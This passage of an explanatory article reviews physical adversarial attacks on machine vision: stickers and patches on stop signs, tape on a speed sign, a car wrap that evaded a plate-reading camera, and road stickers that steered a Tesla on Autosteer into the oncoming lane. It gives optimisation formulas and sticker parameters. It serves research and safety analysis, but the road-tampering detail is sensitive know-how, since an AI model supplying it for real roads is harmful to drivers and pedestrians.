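Here v is a randomly chosen view, such as a rotation combined with a change of brightness, and E is the average over all such views. P(t | v(x′)) is the probability that the network gives the chosen wrong label t to x′ in that view. The second term penalises visible change, measured by a distance d between the altered and original objects in the same view, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The method is called expectation over transformation.

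The program cannot calculate the average exactly, so at each step it draws a batch of random views, computes the gradient for each and averages the gradients. For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface, and a view is a computer-generated picture of the object from some angle. Each pixel of that picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the program can trace the gradient back to the surface.

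Athalye and colleagues first tested flat images, each with a random target label. They resized the images, rotated them by up to 22.5° either way, moved them, changed their brightness and added noise. Across 1,000 images, Inception v3 gave the target label in an average of 96.4% of views. The distortions also caused errors on unaltered images, which the network labelled correctly in only 70% of views. For 200 simulated solid objects, viewable from any direction, the average for the target label was 83.4%.

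They then had two objects 3D-printed in colour. Because the printer's colours were inaccurate, the simulated views included random colour errors as well as camera noise and changes in lighting. The table shows how the network labelled 100 photographs of each object.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, altered to be a "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
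| Baseball, altered to be an "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labeled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. When it didn't label the altered turtle a "rifle", it often labeled it a "revolver" or a "holster". People took the photographs while walking around the objects, and the simulated camera distance had varied by only a fifth, so the result is stronger evidence about angle than about distance. Athalye and colleagues point out that the method isn't guaranteed to work for views outside the simulated range, and that a wider range generally requires a more visible change.

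In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) varied the surroundings as well. Their program pasted a round patch into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted the patch until the network tended to label the picture "toaster" whatever else was in it. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the scene in advance. In their demonstration, the network VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the printed patch on the table, the label was "toaster" with 99% confidence.

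The patch is easy to see, but a person still recognizes the banana. Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier has to give one label to a picture with several objects, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, was much less effective. However, the systematic tests were digital and included networks used to design the patch. The printed patch fooled another company's phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture.

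### The stop signs of 2017

The best-known physical adversarial examples are the stop signs of Eykholt and colleagues. They searched for a perturbation r by solving

minimise λ‖M·r‖ + N(M·r) + E[loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·r), t)].

The last term is again an average over many views xᵢ of the sign. Some of the views were real photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light, because the researchers expected simulation alone to miss some physical effects. Tᵢ turns and scales the perturbation to match the sign in each photograph, and t is the wrong label the researchers wanted the network to give.

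M is a mask with a value of 1 where stickers may go and 0 elsewhere, so the background stays untouched. To choose where the stickers would go, Eykholt and colleagues first allowed changes anywhere on the sign but used a penalty that favours a few concentrated ones. This showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then put the mask over those places, shaped it to look like graffiti, and ran the search again.

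N measures how hard the perturbation's colours are to print. For each colour, the program multiplies the distances between that colour and every colour the printer can produce. The product is zero if the printer can match the colour exactly and grows as the colour moves away from the printable range. Sharif and colleagues introduced this score in 2016 for patterned spectacle frames that misled face recognition.

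The researchers trained two classifiers to attack:

- LISA-CNN, a small convolutional network, learned the 17 most common signs in LISA, a collection of pictures of American road signs. It was 91% accurate on test images.
- GTSRB-CNN learned from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, with American stop signs in place of the German ones. It was 95.7% accurate.

For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60°. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the chosen wrong label and had recognised an unaltered sign from the same position. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a smartphone to a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, and drove towards it at up to 20 mph. They cropped the sign out of every tenth frame and gave it to the classifier.

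| Design | Classifier | Wrong label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers like graffiti on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
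| Poster of a right-turn sign with an altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | – |

Each percentage from the stationary tests is based on only 15 photographs, and some attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at 45°, for example, LISA-CNN gave the sign with black and white stickers a 37% probability of being "Speed Limit 45" and a 31% probability of being "Stop". The graffiti design failed five times, four of them also at 5 feet.

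Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture by hand to match those used in the search. With a less exact crop, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The stickers still produced a wrong label of any kind in 90% of cases on LISA-CNN and 100% on GTSRB-CNN. The researchers also had full access to both classifiers, and left attacks without such access as an open question.

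All these tests targeted a classifier that the researchers had trained on pictures of signs. In the drive-by tests, the car only carried the phone and did not react to the classifier's output. Press accounts often get this wrong. ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape*, for example, describes stickers that made an automated car mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph sign and start moving. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette correctly describes the result as a trick played on a computer vision system.

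### The objection from detectors

A classifier can label a sign only after the sign has been located. A car's camera films a whole street, so its software needs a detector, which finds each object in the scene, draws a box around it and labels it. David Forsyth's group at the University of Illinois argued in 2017 that altered signs are far less dangerous for this reason.

Their first test appeared in July, before most of the work on averaging over views. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) altered pictures of stop signs to fool YOLO, a fast detector that predicts boxes and labels together from a grid laid over the image. They printed the pictures on A4 paper and photographed the prints. At half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by repeated gradient steps. At a metre and a half, it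 found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones.

Lu and colleagues concluded that a perturbation works only over a narrow range of distances. The figures for the longer distance are weak evidence, because YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs, which left few correct detections for the attack to disrupt. In a more realistic outdoor test, they attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely mislabelled an altered sign. In one case it labelled the sign a "sports ball", but only for two frames. A car that used the majority label from recent frames would ignore such a brief error.

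These perturbations came from ordinary digital attacks, which don't account for changes in view. Eykholt and colleagues had accounted for such changes when designing their signs, so the Illinois group tested those next. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, from October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on the published photographs and videos. Faster R-CNN first proposes boxes that may contain an object and then classifies each one. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

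Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why a classifier of cropped signs is a poor stand-in for a detector:

- Cropping a sign closely and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which are the very things the attack was supposed to withstand.
- The classifiers worked on images of 32×32 pixels, whereas each prediction in YOLO draws on at least 64×64. An attacker may need to change fewer pixels to confuse the smaller image.
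- A detector's boxes are never exact, so the stickers appear in a slightly different place in each one.
- A detector also sees what surrounds the sign.

They concluded that there was no evidence yet that a physical object could fool a detector, but did not claim that it was impossible. Their test couldn't have ruled it out, because Eykholt and colleagues had designed the signs for two other networks. The test showed that the stickers didn't transfer to detectors, but stickers made for a detector might still fool it.

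### Signs made for detectors

Two months later, the same group produced such signs in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They computed a single pattern for stop signs in frames from 12 videos, and it made Faster R-CNN miss or mislabel the sign in other videos. The same images also fooled YOLO. But the changes had to be large, and printing made them less effective. Of three printed patterns, two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third and most extreme worked in a drive-by video, although Lu and colleagues note that poor contrast with the tree behind the sign may have helped.

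Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, fooled the same type of detector more consistently. They averaged the loss over random views and backgrounds. They also averaged it over all the boxes that Faster R-CNN proposed, because the detector would still find the sign if even one box kept the right label. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering.

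They set up each printed sign next to a real one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame. The table shows the number of frames in which the detector gave each answer for the altered sign.

| Intended answer | Frames | "Stop sign" | Intended answer given | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
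| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Anything but a stop sign | 367 | 0 | 6 ("bird") | 361 |

Taking a majority vote over frames would not have helped here, because the detector hardly ever gave the correct answer. The signs were much less effective against other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran eight other models on their 15 indoor photographs of the last sign, and six of the models detected a stop sign in every photograph. They also say that car makers probably don't use a general-purpose detector like the one they attacked, which has categories for objects such as sports balls and cakes.

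Eykholt's group also answered the objection in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), where they tried to make the detector YOLO v2 miss a stop sign. YOLO v2 divides an image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, so the program searched for a pattern that lowered the highest probability of "stop sign" in any of the 1,805 boxes. At each step, it moved and rotated the sign at random, because earlier versions had failed as soon as the sign changed position. It also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, which gave smoother patterns that a camera can pick up from further away.

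The researchers filmed the signs starting from 30 feet away and continued until the signs left the frame. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each detector found no stop sign. The researchers had designed the signs for YOLO v2 alone, so the figures for Faster R-CNN show how well the attack transfers to another detector.

| Design | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
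|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | 85.6 | 72.5 | 85.9 | 40.2 |
| Two rectangular stickers | 85.0 | 63.5 | 58.9 | 18.9 |

They also made a sticker that YOLO v2 mistook for a stop sign. When several copies were on a wall or cupboard, the detector reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

The claim that no printed sign could fool a detector was therefore out of date within a year, but part of the objection still stands. A sign made for one detector often fails to fool another, especially outdoors, and the tests from 30 feet don't show whether a car would have recognised the sign earlier in its approach. Eykholt and colleagues also left open whether a detector's error would change what a complete driving system does, which researchers later examined in tests of commercial sign recognition.

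### Tape on a speed limit sign

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the computer-security company McAfee, reports a test on production cars. Researchers stuck a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 (TechSpot, *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*). The cameras in a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X read the sign as 85.

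The camera system was the EyeQ3 from Mobileye, a supplier to many car makers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, the system passes the speed limits it reads to functions such as Tesla's cruise control. After the misreading, the car sped up only once the driver had switched on the cruise control by double-tapping a lever, the researchers told The Register (2020). It began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver slowed it down safely.

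The result applies to one generation of equipment. Fortune (2020) reports that Tesla stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016 and that the tape did not fool Mobileye's latest camera. ITPro reports that it did not fool newer Teslas either. McAfee informed both companies in the autumn of 2019, and neither planned to fix the older system. The number of cars affected is unclear. The Register says that EyeQ3 was in more than 40 million vehicles, but ITPro gives that figure for all Mobileye technology.

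Whether the taped sign is an adversarial example depends on how people read it. The Drive's *Here's What's Really Going On in That Video of a Tesla* stresses that the researchers looked for changes that would still let a person easily read the sign as 35. Mobileye replied that a person could have misread the sign too.

### A patterned car in 2026

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in vinyl with a chaotic pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Flock's cameras read number plates and identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and body style. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, Swearingen had run about 31 million tests of his computer-generated patterns beforehand.

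The test measured only whether the system would classify the vehicle as a car. By Swearingen's account it didn't, although the Yaris was visible in the camera's footage. Carscoops calls this a single test and notes that the video had not yet been released. The article gives no success rate or comparison with the same car unwrapped, and doesn't say whether the camera read the number plate. The wrap may have fooled a commercial detector once, but nobody can yet tell how often it would do so at other distances or angles, or in different light.

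## Lane markings and the Tesla Autopilot experiments

Automated lane centering uses a camera to find the edges of the lane and steers to keep the car in the middle. A false line on the road can therefore make the car veer without any input from the driver. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes the best-known attempt to cause this. The lab is part of Tencent, a Chinese technology company that was a Tesla shareholder, as the South China Morning Post noted. It tested one car, a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software 2018.6.1.

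The researchers turned on a dry car's wipers by showing it a picture, used stickers to lead the car into the oncoming lane, and steered it with a gamepad after breaking into its software. Press accounts often failed to distinguish between these results, although the gamepad control did not involve adversarial examples.

Autopilot combined lane centering, which Tesla calls Autosteer, with cruise control and other driver-assistance features. The driver had to supervise it and be ready to take over at any time.

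### From camera image to steering

The researchers had broken into Autopilot's computer in earlier work, so they could study its programs and watch them run. They reconstructed roughly the following sequence, and caution that it may not match Tesla's original design:

1. A front camera records an image of 1280×960 pixels, with 16-bit brightness values.
2. A program compresses the range of brightness to suit the neural network.
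3. One large network, which also handles most of Autopilot's other visual tasks, produces a "lane image" of 640×416 values. High values mark places where the network detects a lane line.
4. Other programs trace lines through the lane image, discard likely false detections and decide what type each line is.
5. The lines go into a continuously updated map of the car's surroundings, along with the road shoulders and the lanes detected earlier.
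6. The controller locates the car on this map and sends commands to the steering.

The neural network does only the third step. If a sticker changes the network's output, that output must still pass the later checks, and the resulting line must affect the controller's choice of path. The researchers didn't analyse the controller in detail. They reasoned that it depends on the camera's input, so anyone who can change that input can change the car's course.

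### The wipers and particle swarm search

Tesla's automatic wipers used a fisheye camera with a 120-degree view of the windscreen instead of an ordinary rain sensor. A separate, smaller network processed the images and returned a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the glass was to be wet. The researchers wanted a high score from a dry windscreen. They intercepted images bound for the network, substituted their own and read the resulting score. A score of about 0.25 was enough to count as a success.

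Even with this access, the researchers could not compute a gradient, because Tesla had converted the network's arithmetic to 8-bit whole numbers and compiled some of its layers in a private format. They therefore treated the network as a black box. Each query took at least a second, and estimating a single gradient for a 1280×960 image, at two queries per pixel, would take about 2.5 million queries, or four weeks. The researchers tried a published gradient-estimation attack and also tried training a substitute network, but found both too slow.

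Particle swarm optimisation worked better. It needs no gradient, only the score of each candidate. A "particle" here is one candidate noise pattern for the whole image, and the researchers used 50 of them:

1. Generate 50 random noise patterns, with every value below 1,000 in the camera's 16-bit format.
2. Add each pattern to the original image and record the rain score.
3. Move each pattern partly towards the best version of itself so far, and partly towards the best pattern that any of the 50 has found.
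4. Repeat from step 2 until the score stops rising.

In the usual form of the method, the step for each pixel value is

new step = w·(previous step) + c₁r₁·(own best − current value) + c₂r₂·(swarm's best − current value).

The constants w, c₁ and c₂ set how much each part of the step counts, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose one value in a pattern is 200 after rising by 40 in the last round. It was 260 in that pattern's best version and is 500 in the swarm's best pattern. If w is 0.3, c₁ and c₂ are 1, and both random numbers are 0.5, the step is 12 + 30 + 150 = 192, so the value becomes 392. The random numbers keep the patterns from all following the same path, and the previous step can carry a pattern past a spot that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

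One run of this search raised the rain score of an image from 0.0113 to 0.8204. The researchers could hardly see a difference between the two images, but when they fed the altered one to the car with the automatic wipers on, the wipers began to move very fast. This is an ordinary digital adversarial example that targets a commercial network in a production car. The researchers give the scores for only one image, so the success rate is unknown.

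To make the attack work outside the computer, the researchers next confined the noise to a patch, as Brown and colleagues had done with their "toaster" sticker. The score was lower but still above the threshold, but they could not reproduce the patch's shape and brightness accurately enough in front of a real camera.

They solved this by putting a television in view of the real car's camera. The program changed the picture on the screen, the camera recorded it, and the program used the resulting rain score to choose the next change. Unlike the methods that average over simulated views, this needs no model of the camera or the lighting, because every trial uses the real ones.

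Scattered black and white dots hardly raised the score, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. Worley noise, a computer-generated texture that can resemble water, stone or living cells, turned on the wipers, as water sprinkled on the windscreen did. The researchers think the network responds mainly to texture. If so, the mistake is less strange than labelling a panda "gibbon", because the picture had some of the texture of real water.

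### Erasing a lane line

The researchers then tried to make Autopilot fail to detect a real lane line. They used black-box searches to alter the left-hand line and the area around it, and corrected the patterns for perspective so that they could lie flat on a road. They ruled out blinding the camera or covering the line because either would defeat any lane detector. To find the camera pixels that belonged to the line, they added blank rows to the 640×416 lane image until it measured 640×480, then doubled its size.

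Adding heavy noise to the line in the image file made the line disappear from the network's output, but weaker noise had little effect. Patches placed around a real line also hid it, and the car's display then showed only the line on the right. These were the smallest patches that worked, but the researchers still considered them too conspicuous for a driver to miss. They concluded that lane recognition "has good robustness" in ordinary conditions, without glare, rain, snow or dust. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken or partly hidden lines.

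### A false lane at an intersection

A network that can detect a faded, interrupted line might also detect one in marks that aren't part of a line. To test this, the researchers added three tiny squares to a camera image. The network detected a lane there with high confidence.

They then stuck small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the painted lines stop, and let the car cross with Autosteer on. The stickers led diagonally from the right-hand edge of the car's lane towards the centre line on the far side. The car treated them as a continuation of its right-hand line. By the middle of the intersection, it was treating the real centre line ahead as the right-hand edge of its lane, so it drove to the left of that line, into the oncoming lane.

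This result made the report famous, but the researchers don't state the car's speed, the number of attempts or how often the car followed the stickers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) says the false lane had not yet been demonstrated in real driving conditions. That is fair if "real driving conditions" means ordinary traffic, but a real car did follow the stickers with Autosteer on.

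The researchers blame the car's design as well as the network. In their test, the car steered using only the lanes its camera recognised, and it had no check to stop it from following a lane into the oncoming side of the road. Such a check could have prevented the error even if the network had mistaken the stickers for a line.

### The gamepad and the press accounts

The researchers also showed that someone who breaks into Autopilot's software can turn the steering wheel with a wireless gamepad. This attack did not rely on a neural network making a mistake. They state that the wiper and lane attacks don't require breaking into the target car. They used access to their own car to develop these attacks, but any car with the same system would encounter the same stickers when it drove over them.

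InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* makes this distinction correctly. Other accounts contain mistakes, several of which still circulate:

- CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* attributes both the remote steering and the drive into the wrong lane to a vulnerability in the car's firmware. It also describes the stickers as lying over road markings, and GearBrain's *Hackers trick Tesla Autopilot to swerve into opposite lane using white stickers* has them changing the shape of existing markings. The stickers were where there was no line.
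- Dellinger, in *Tiny red stickers managed to trick Tesla’s Autopilot software*, calls the stickers red. The researchers had used red to mark their positions in the figures. He also writes that Tesla had dealt with the problems in security patches, but Tesla claimed this only for the steering intrusion.
- Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked* describes the pictures that started the wipers as images of water. They were generated noise.
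- Futurism states as a fact that Tesla trained the network to recognise broken and faded lines, which the researchers only suspected.
- In a 2020 article, MIT Technology Review has the car veering into the wrong lane "in traffic". GearBrain calls the same test a closed-road demonstration. The researchers mention neither traffic nor a road closure.

Business Insider reports that the car easily handled a blurred left-hand line, but also that the blurring made it stop recognising the line. Both can be true, because the outcome depended on how strong the noise used to blur the line was.

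The number of stickers is also less certain than most accounts suggest. They say there were three, but the researchers mention three only for the squares in the digital image.

### Tesla's replies in 2019

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies alongside its findings. On the wipers, Tesla said that drivers would not encounter a television directly in front of the windscreen and that this was not a safety issue. It also said that the automatic setting was still in beta and that drivers could control the wipers themselves. The researchers had suggested that an attacker could use a roadside screen or an advertising display in a taxi's rear window, but they didn't test either.

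Tesla wrote that the false-lane demonstration was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be prepared to do so. It said it had fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad demonstration with updates in 2017 and 2018, before the group reported this research.

According to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, the report did not qualify for a payment under Tesla's programme for people who find security flaws, though a spokesperson praised the effort behind it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter, "Solid work by Keen, as usual". Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, told FreightWaves that the stickers were a deliberate modification of the road, not a bug, and were "more akin to a booby trap".

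Neither Tesla nor Dans disputed that the car had followed the stickers. They objected that someone would have to tamper with a road and that the driver would then have to fail to intervene. The tampering takes only a few stickers. The 2019 test could not show whether drivers would intervene in time, and researchers tried to determine this in a later paper.

### Searching for the best sticker

Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, automated the search for stickers that create a false lane. Several of the researchers worked at Keen Security Lab, and the team used the same car model, hardware version and software version as in the 2019 experiments. They assumed an attacker who owns a car of the target's model and can run tests on it, but starts with no knowledge of its lane detector.

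Moving stickers around on a real road until one works is slow, so Jing and colleagues did the search in the computer. They drew each candidate into a camera image, passed the image through the car's own lane detector and measured the line that came out. To make sure that they could later build the result, they described the stickers by eight physical quantities instead of by separate pixels:

- the length and width of each sticker;
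- its distance ahead of the camera and to the side;
- the gap between neighbouring stickers;
- the increase in brightness compared with the road;
- the angle of rotation;
- the number of stickers.

A standard camera model converts a position on the road into a position in the image. For a point X metres to the side, Y metres above the camera and Z metres ahead, the pixel coordinates are

u = Fₓ·X/Z + cₓ and v = c_y − F_y·Y/Z,

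where Fₓ and F_y describe the camera's magnification and (cₓ, c_y) is the centre of the image. A point on the road has a negative Y, since it lies below the camera. Suppose that both magnifications are 1,000 pixels and the camera is 1.4 metres above the road. A sticker 1 cm wide and 1.5 m long, with its near end 13 m away, then covers less than one pixel across and about 11 pixels from end to end. The whole perturbation would be a short, faint stroke in an image of more than a million pixels.

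A good sticker should be hard to see but produce a clear line. Jing and colleagues combined the two aims in a score,

S = visibility of the false lane / visibility of the sticker.

The visibility of the false lane is the sum of the brightness values of its pixels in the network's output, where brighter means more confident. The visibility of the sticker is the total brightness it adds to the pixels it covers. A sticker that covers 20 pixels and brightens each by 12 has a visibility of 240. If it produces a lane of 600 pixels with a value of 200 each, the lane's visibility is 120,000 and the score is 120,000 / 240 = 500. Doubling the brightness the sticker adds would halve the score unless the lane also became more visible.

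The score is easy to compute, but it measures neither what a driver notices nor what the car does. A strip of faint pixels can have the same total as a single bright dot, even though people may notice one more easily than the other. A weak lane can also get a high score if the sticker is faint enough.

### Five search methods

Jing and colleagues compared five ways to find the highest score. None of them needs a gradient.

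- Particle swarm optimisation moves the candidates as in the wiper test.
- Beetle antennae search tests two opposite points around each candidate and moves towards the better one.
- Beetle swarm optimisation combines these two rules.
- Artificial bee colony concentrates the search around the best candidates and abandons places that stop yielding improvements.
- Simulated annealing tries random nearby points and sometimes accepts a worse one, but does so less often as the search goes on.

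Each method had 30 candidates and 30 rounds. Particle swarm optimisation found the highest score and had the highest average over its ten best candidates. The bee colony method settled sooner, but on a lower score.

They also tried starting with a large sticker, 20 cm wide and 3 m long, and shrinking it. They optimised the width, the length and then the distance from the car one at a time, holding the others fixed. This took 1,262 runs of the lane detector and reached a score of 369.09. Particle swarm optimisation took 87 runs to reach 449.70, because it can adjust all three quantities together.

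In the shrinking test, reducing the sticker's width from 20 cm to 1 cm cut its area by a factor of 20 but raised the score only from 23.88 to 74.82. The false lane had therefore probably become much weaker, even though the score improved.

Jing and colleagues left two of the eight quantities out of the search. They fixed the number of stickers, because a whole number is awkward to combine with continuous quantities, and the angle, because it depends on where the attacker wants to send the car. A single sticker also has no gap, so the search for one covered five quantities. They then repeated the search for one to five stickers at angles of up to 30 degrees on either side. The number of stickers made little difference, but the average score fell from 466.2 for straight stickers to 267.6 at 30 degrees on the left, and from 293.1 to 176.5 on the right. The lower scores matter to an attacker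 because diverting a car may require a line at an angle to the road.

### The five test scenes

The table shows the best single sticker the search found in each of five scenes. The brightness increase is on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Scene | Width | Length | Distance ahead | Distance to side | Added brightness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, bright ground, nothing else in view | 1 cm | 117 cm | 15.30 m | 2.23 m | 12 | 579.11 |
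| Clean, bright ground, other objects in view | 5 cm | 59 cm | 13.37 m | 2.27 m | 28 | 177.13 |
| Clean, dark ground, other objects in view | 3 cm | 72 cm | 12.53 m | 1.51 m | 12 | 315.33 |
| Underground garage, clean and dim | 1 cm | 133 cm | 11.68 m | 1.79 m | 7 | 562.81 |
| Dirty, bright corner, other objects in view | 1 cm | 83 cm | 10.14 m | 2.38 m | 25 | 107.64 |

The best stickers were all long and narrow, like a lane line, but much thinner. A very faint one was enough on clean ground with nothing else in view. In the dirty corner, the best score was less than a fifth of the best score in the first scene.

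None of the original images contained a lane line on the side where the researchers wanted one. The results therefore show that a sticker can make the network detect a line where none exists, but not that it can override a real one. Jing and colleagues left attacks on real lines for future work.

### The drive at the crossroads

For the road tests, the researchers used white stickers 1 cm wide, either one 1.5 m long or two 40 cm long with a 70 cm gap between them. They drove towards the stickers from 15 metres away to 3 metres and recorded 60 lane images. The network detected a false line in bright and dark conditions, though a weaker one when the stickers were at 15 or 30 degrees. The researchers couldn't precisely control the brightness of a real sticker, and white stands out against a road, so the real stickers were probably easier to see than the faint marks that the search had found.

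In the final test, the researchers placed stickers at a crossroads and drove through with Autosteer on. There, the car began to follow the false lane to the left. It ended up 5.1 metres off course, more than two and a half times its width, and continued in the oncoming lane. Its average speed was above 40 km/h, and nobody intervened.

This is better evidence than the 2019 test because the researchers give the speed and the deviation, and show the camera and lane images at four stages. But they describe only one drive, and don't give a success rate or the size of the stickers at the crossroads. They also call their paper the first study of a real vehicle's lane detector, although the 2019 report covered the same car model, software version and type of road. The two results are too closely related to count as independent confirmation, and they don't show whether newer cars are vulnerable.

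### How long the swerve took

Jing and colleagues respond to Tesla's point about driver supervision by arguing that a driver would have no time to intervene. They write that at about 40 km/h the car took only 0.918 seconds to deviate by 5.1 metres. Drivers need between 1.20 and 1.35 seconds to react to an unexpected event, according to a study they cite.

The figure of 0.918 seconds is wrong. It comes from dividing 5.1 metres by 20 km/h (5.56 metres per second), which is half the stated speed. At 40 km/h, the result would be 0.459 seconds. Neither result is the duration of the swerve, because the car was travelling at that speed along the road, not sideways.

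A rough check shows how implausible the figure is. To move a distance d sideways in a time t, with no sideways speed at the start or the end, a car needs an average sideways acceleration of at least

4d/t²

in each half of the manoeuvre. For 5.1 metres in 0.918 seconds, that is about 24 m/s², or two and a half times the acceleration of gravity. Ordinary tyres can't provide nearly that much grip. At 3 m/s², already a brisk swerve, the manoeuvre would take about 2.6 seconds.

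The correction weakens the argument but doesn't settle the matter in Tesla's favour. If the swerve took 2.6 seconds, a driver who reacted after 1.2 seconds would start to correct the car when it had moved about 2.2 metres sideways. But *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), a study of altered road surfaces, gives an average reaction time of 2.3 seconds, by which time the car would have moved almost the full 5.1 metres. An attentive driver could probably limit the deviation, but a slow one might react only once the car was in the oncoming lane. The swerve's real duration could be read from the video's timestamps, but the paper doesn't give it.

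Jing and colleagues also argue that drivers pay less attention when the car steers itself. That is plausible, but the statistics they cite are about distraction by mobile phones, not Autopilot. They didn't test whether a driver unaware of the experiment would notice the stickers or take the wheel in time.

When the researchers informed Tesla, the company confirmed that the attack can change the car's behaviour in Autosteer mode. It stressed again that drivers must pay full attention and mentioned no plan to fix the problem.

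The researchers suggest that a lane detector could reject lines that are much thinner than real ones or that turn too sharply. They also suggest that the controller could take account of oncoming cars, or use satellite positioning to check which side of the road the car is on. A width check would probably catch a 1 cm sticker, since painted lines are usually at least ten times as wide. But a detector that rejects thin, faint marks may also miss worn lines, and recognising such lines appeared to be one of this detector's strengths in the 2019 tests.

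### Whether the stickers are adversarial examples

MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla’s Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* calls the 2019 stickers an adversarial attack, and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2019) classifies them the same way in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*. Under the stricter four-condition definition, whether the tests count as adversarial attacks depends on which of the two sets is considered.

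A visible sticker can still count as an adversarial example, as with the altered road signs. The 2021 stickers largely meet the conditions for one. The network detected no line in the original images, the search kept each quantity within a fixed range, and its specific target was marks that would produce a false lane.

The false lane of 2019 is a weaker case. The researchers describe an optimisation method for the wipers and for erasing lines, but say only that they made the false lane by painting three squares into an image. They seem to have placed the squares by hand. They may have tried many positions and kept one that worked, which would be a crude search, or succeeded on the first attempt, which would mean they had found a general weakness of the detector rather than computed a perturbation. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) calls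 the stickers a "drawing-lane-line attack" and separates them from patches of artificial road dirt, whose patterns come from white-box optimisation. In its authors' experience, drawn lines are less effective than such patches but much easier to put on a road.

The remaining condition, that the correct answer stays the same, depends on what drivers see. If someone painted a full-width false line across the intersection, people might follow it too, and the network would be no more mistaken than they were. A reader of Schneier's blog similarly commented that road markings routinely fool people. The same doubt applies to an experiment in which a drone projected false lane lines onto the road at night and misled a Tesla Model S. Jing and colleagues object that a driver would easily notice the projection, but a driver who notices a line may still believe it is real.

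Thin stickers are less likely to fool a person, but the only evidence for this is the researchers' own judgement of their photographs. They could have shown drivers the intersection with and without the stickers and asked where the lane went. The same test would suit later attacks that put nothing on the road. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes specially shaped roadside objects that cast shadows with bright gaps. Lane detectors misidentified the gaps as markings, and a car with a Comma 3X driver-assistance device left its lane.

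## When a perception error changes how the car drives

A lane detector can misread one camera image without the car noticeably changing course. An attack becomes dangerous only if the error lasts through many images and makes the car steer or brake unsafely. Most of the road-sign experiments did not use a car that could react to the error, and the Tesla sticker tests included only a few drives.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) traces an attack from the camera image to the car's swerve. It targets the automated lane centering in OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that works in more than 80 car models with an added dashboard camera. The attacker lays a printed patch, made to look like a dirty road repair, across the lane.

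### Why one misread image does almost nothing

OpenPilot detects the lane lines, plans a path midway between them and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. For safety, it turns the steering wheel by at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second. Even if the software misreads one frame and calculates a 90° steering angle, the wheel moves only 1.25° before the next frame arrives. At 45 mph, that shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm.

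The shift grows quickly if every frame is wrong in the same direction. For small angles, a car that keeps turning its wheels at a constant rate moves sideways by about

v²·r·t³ / 6L,

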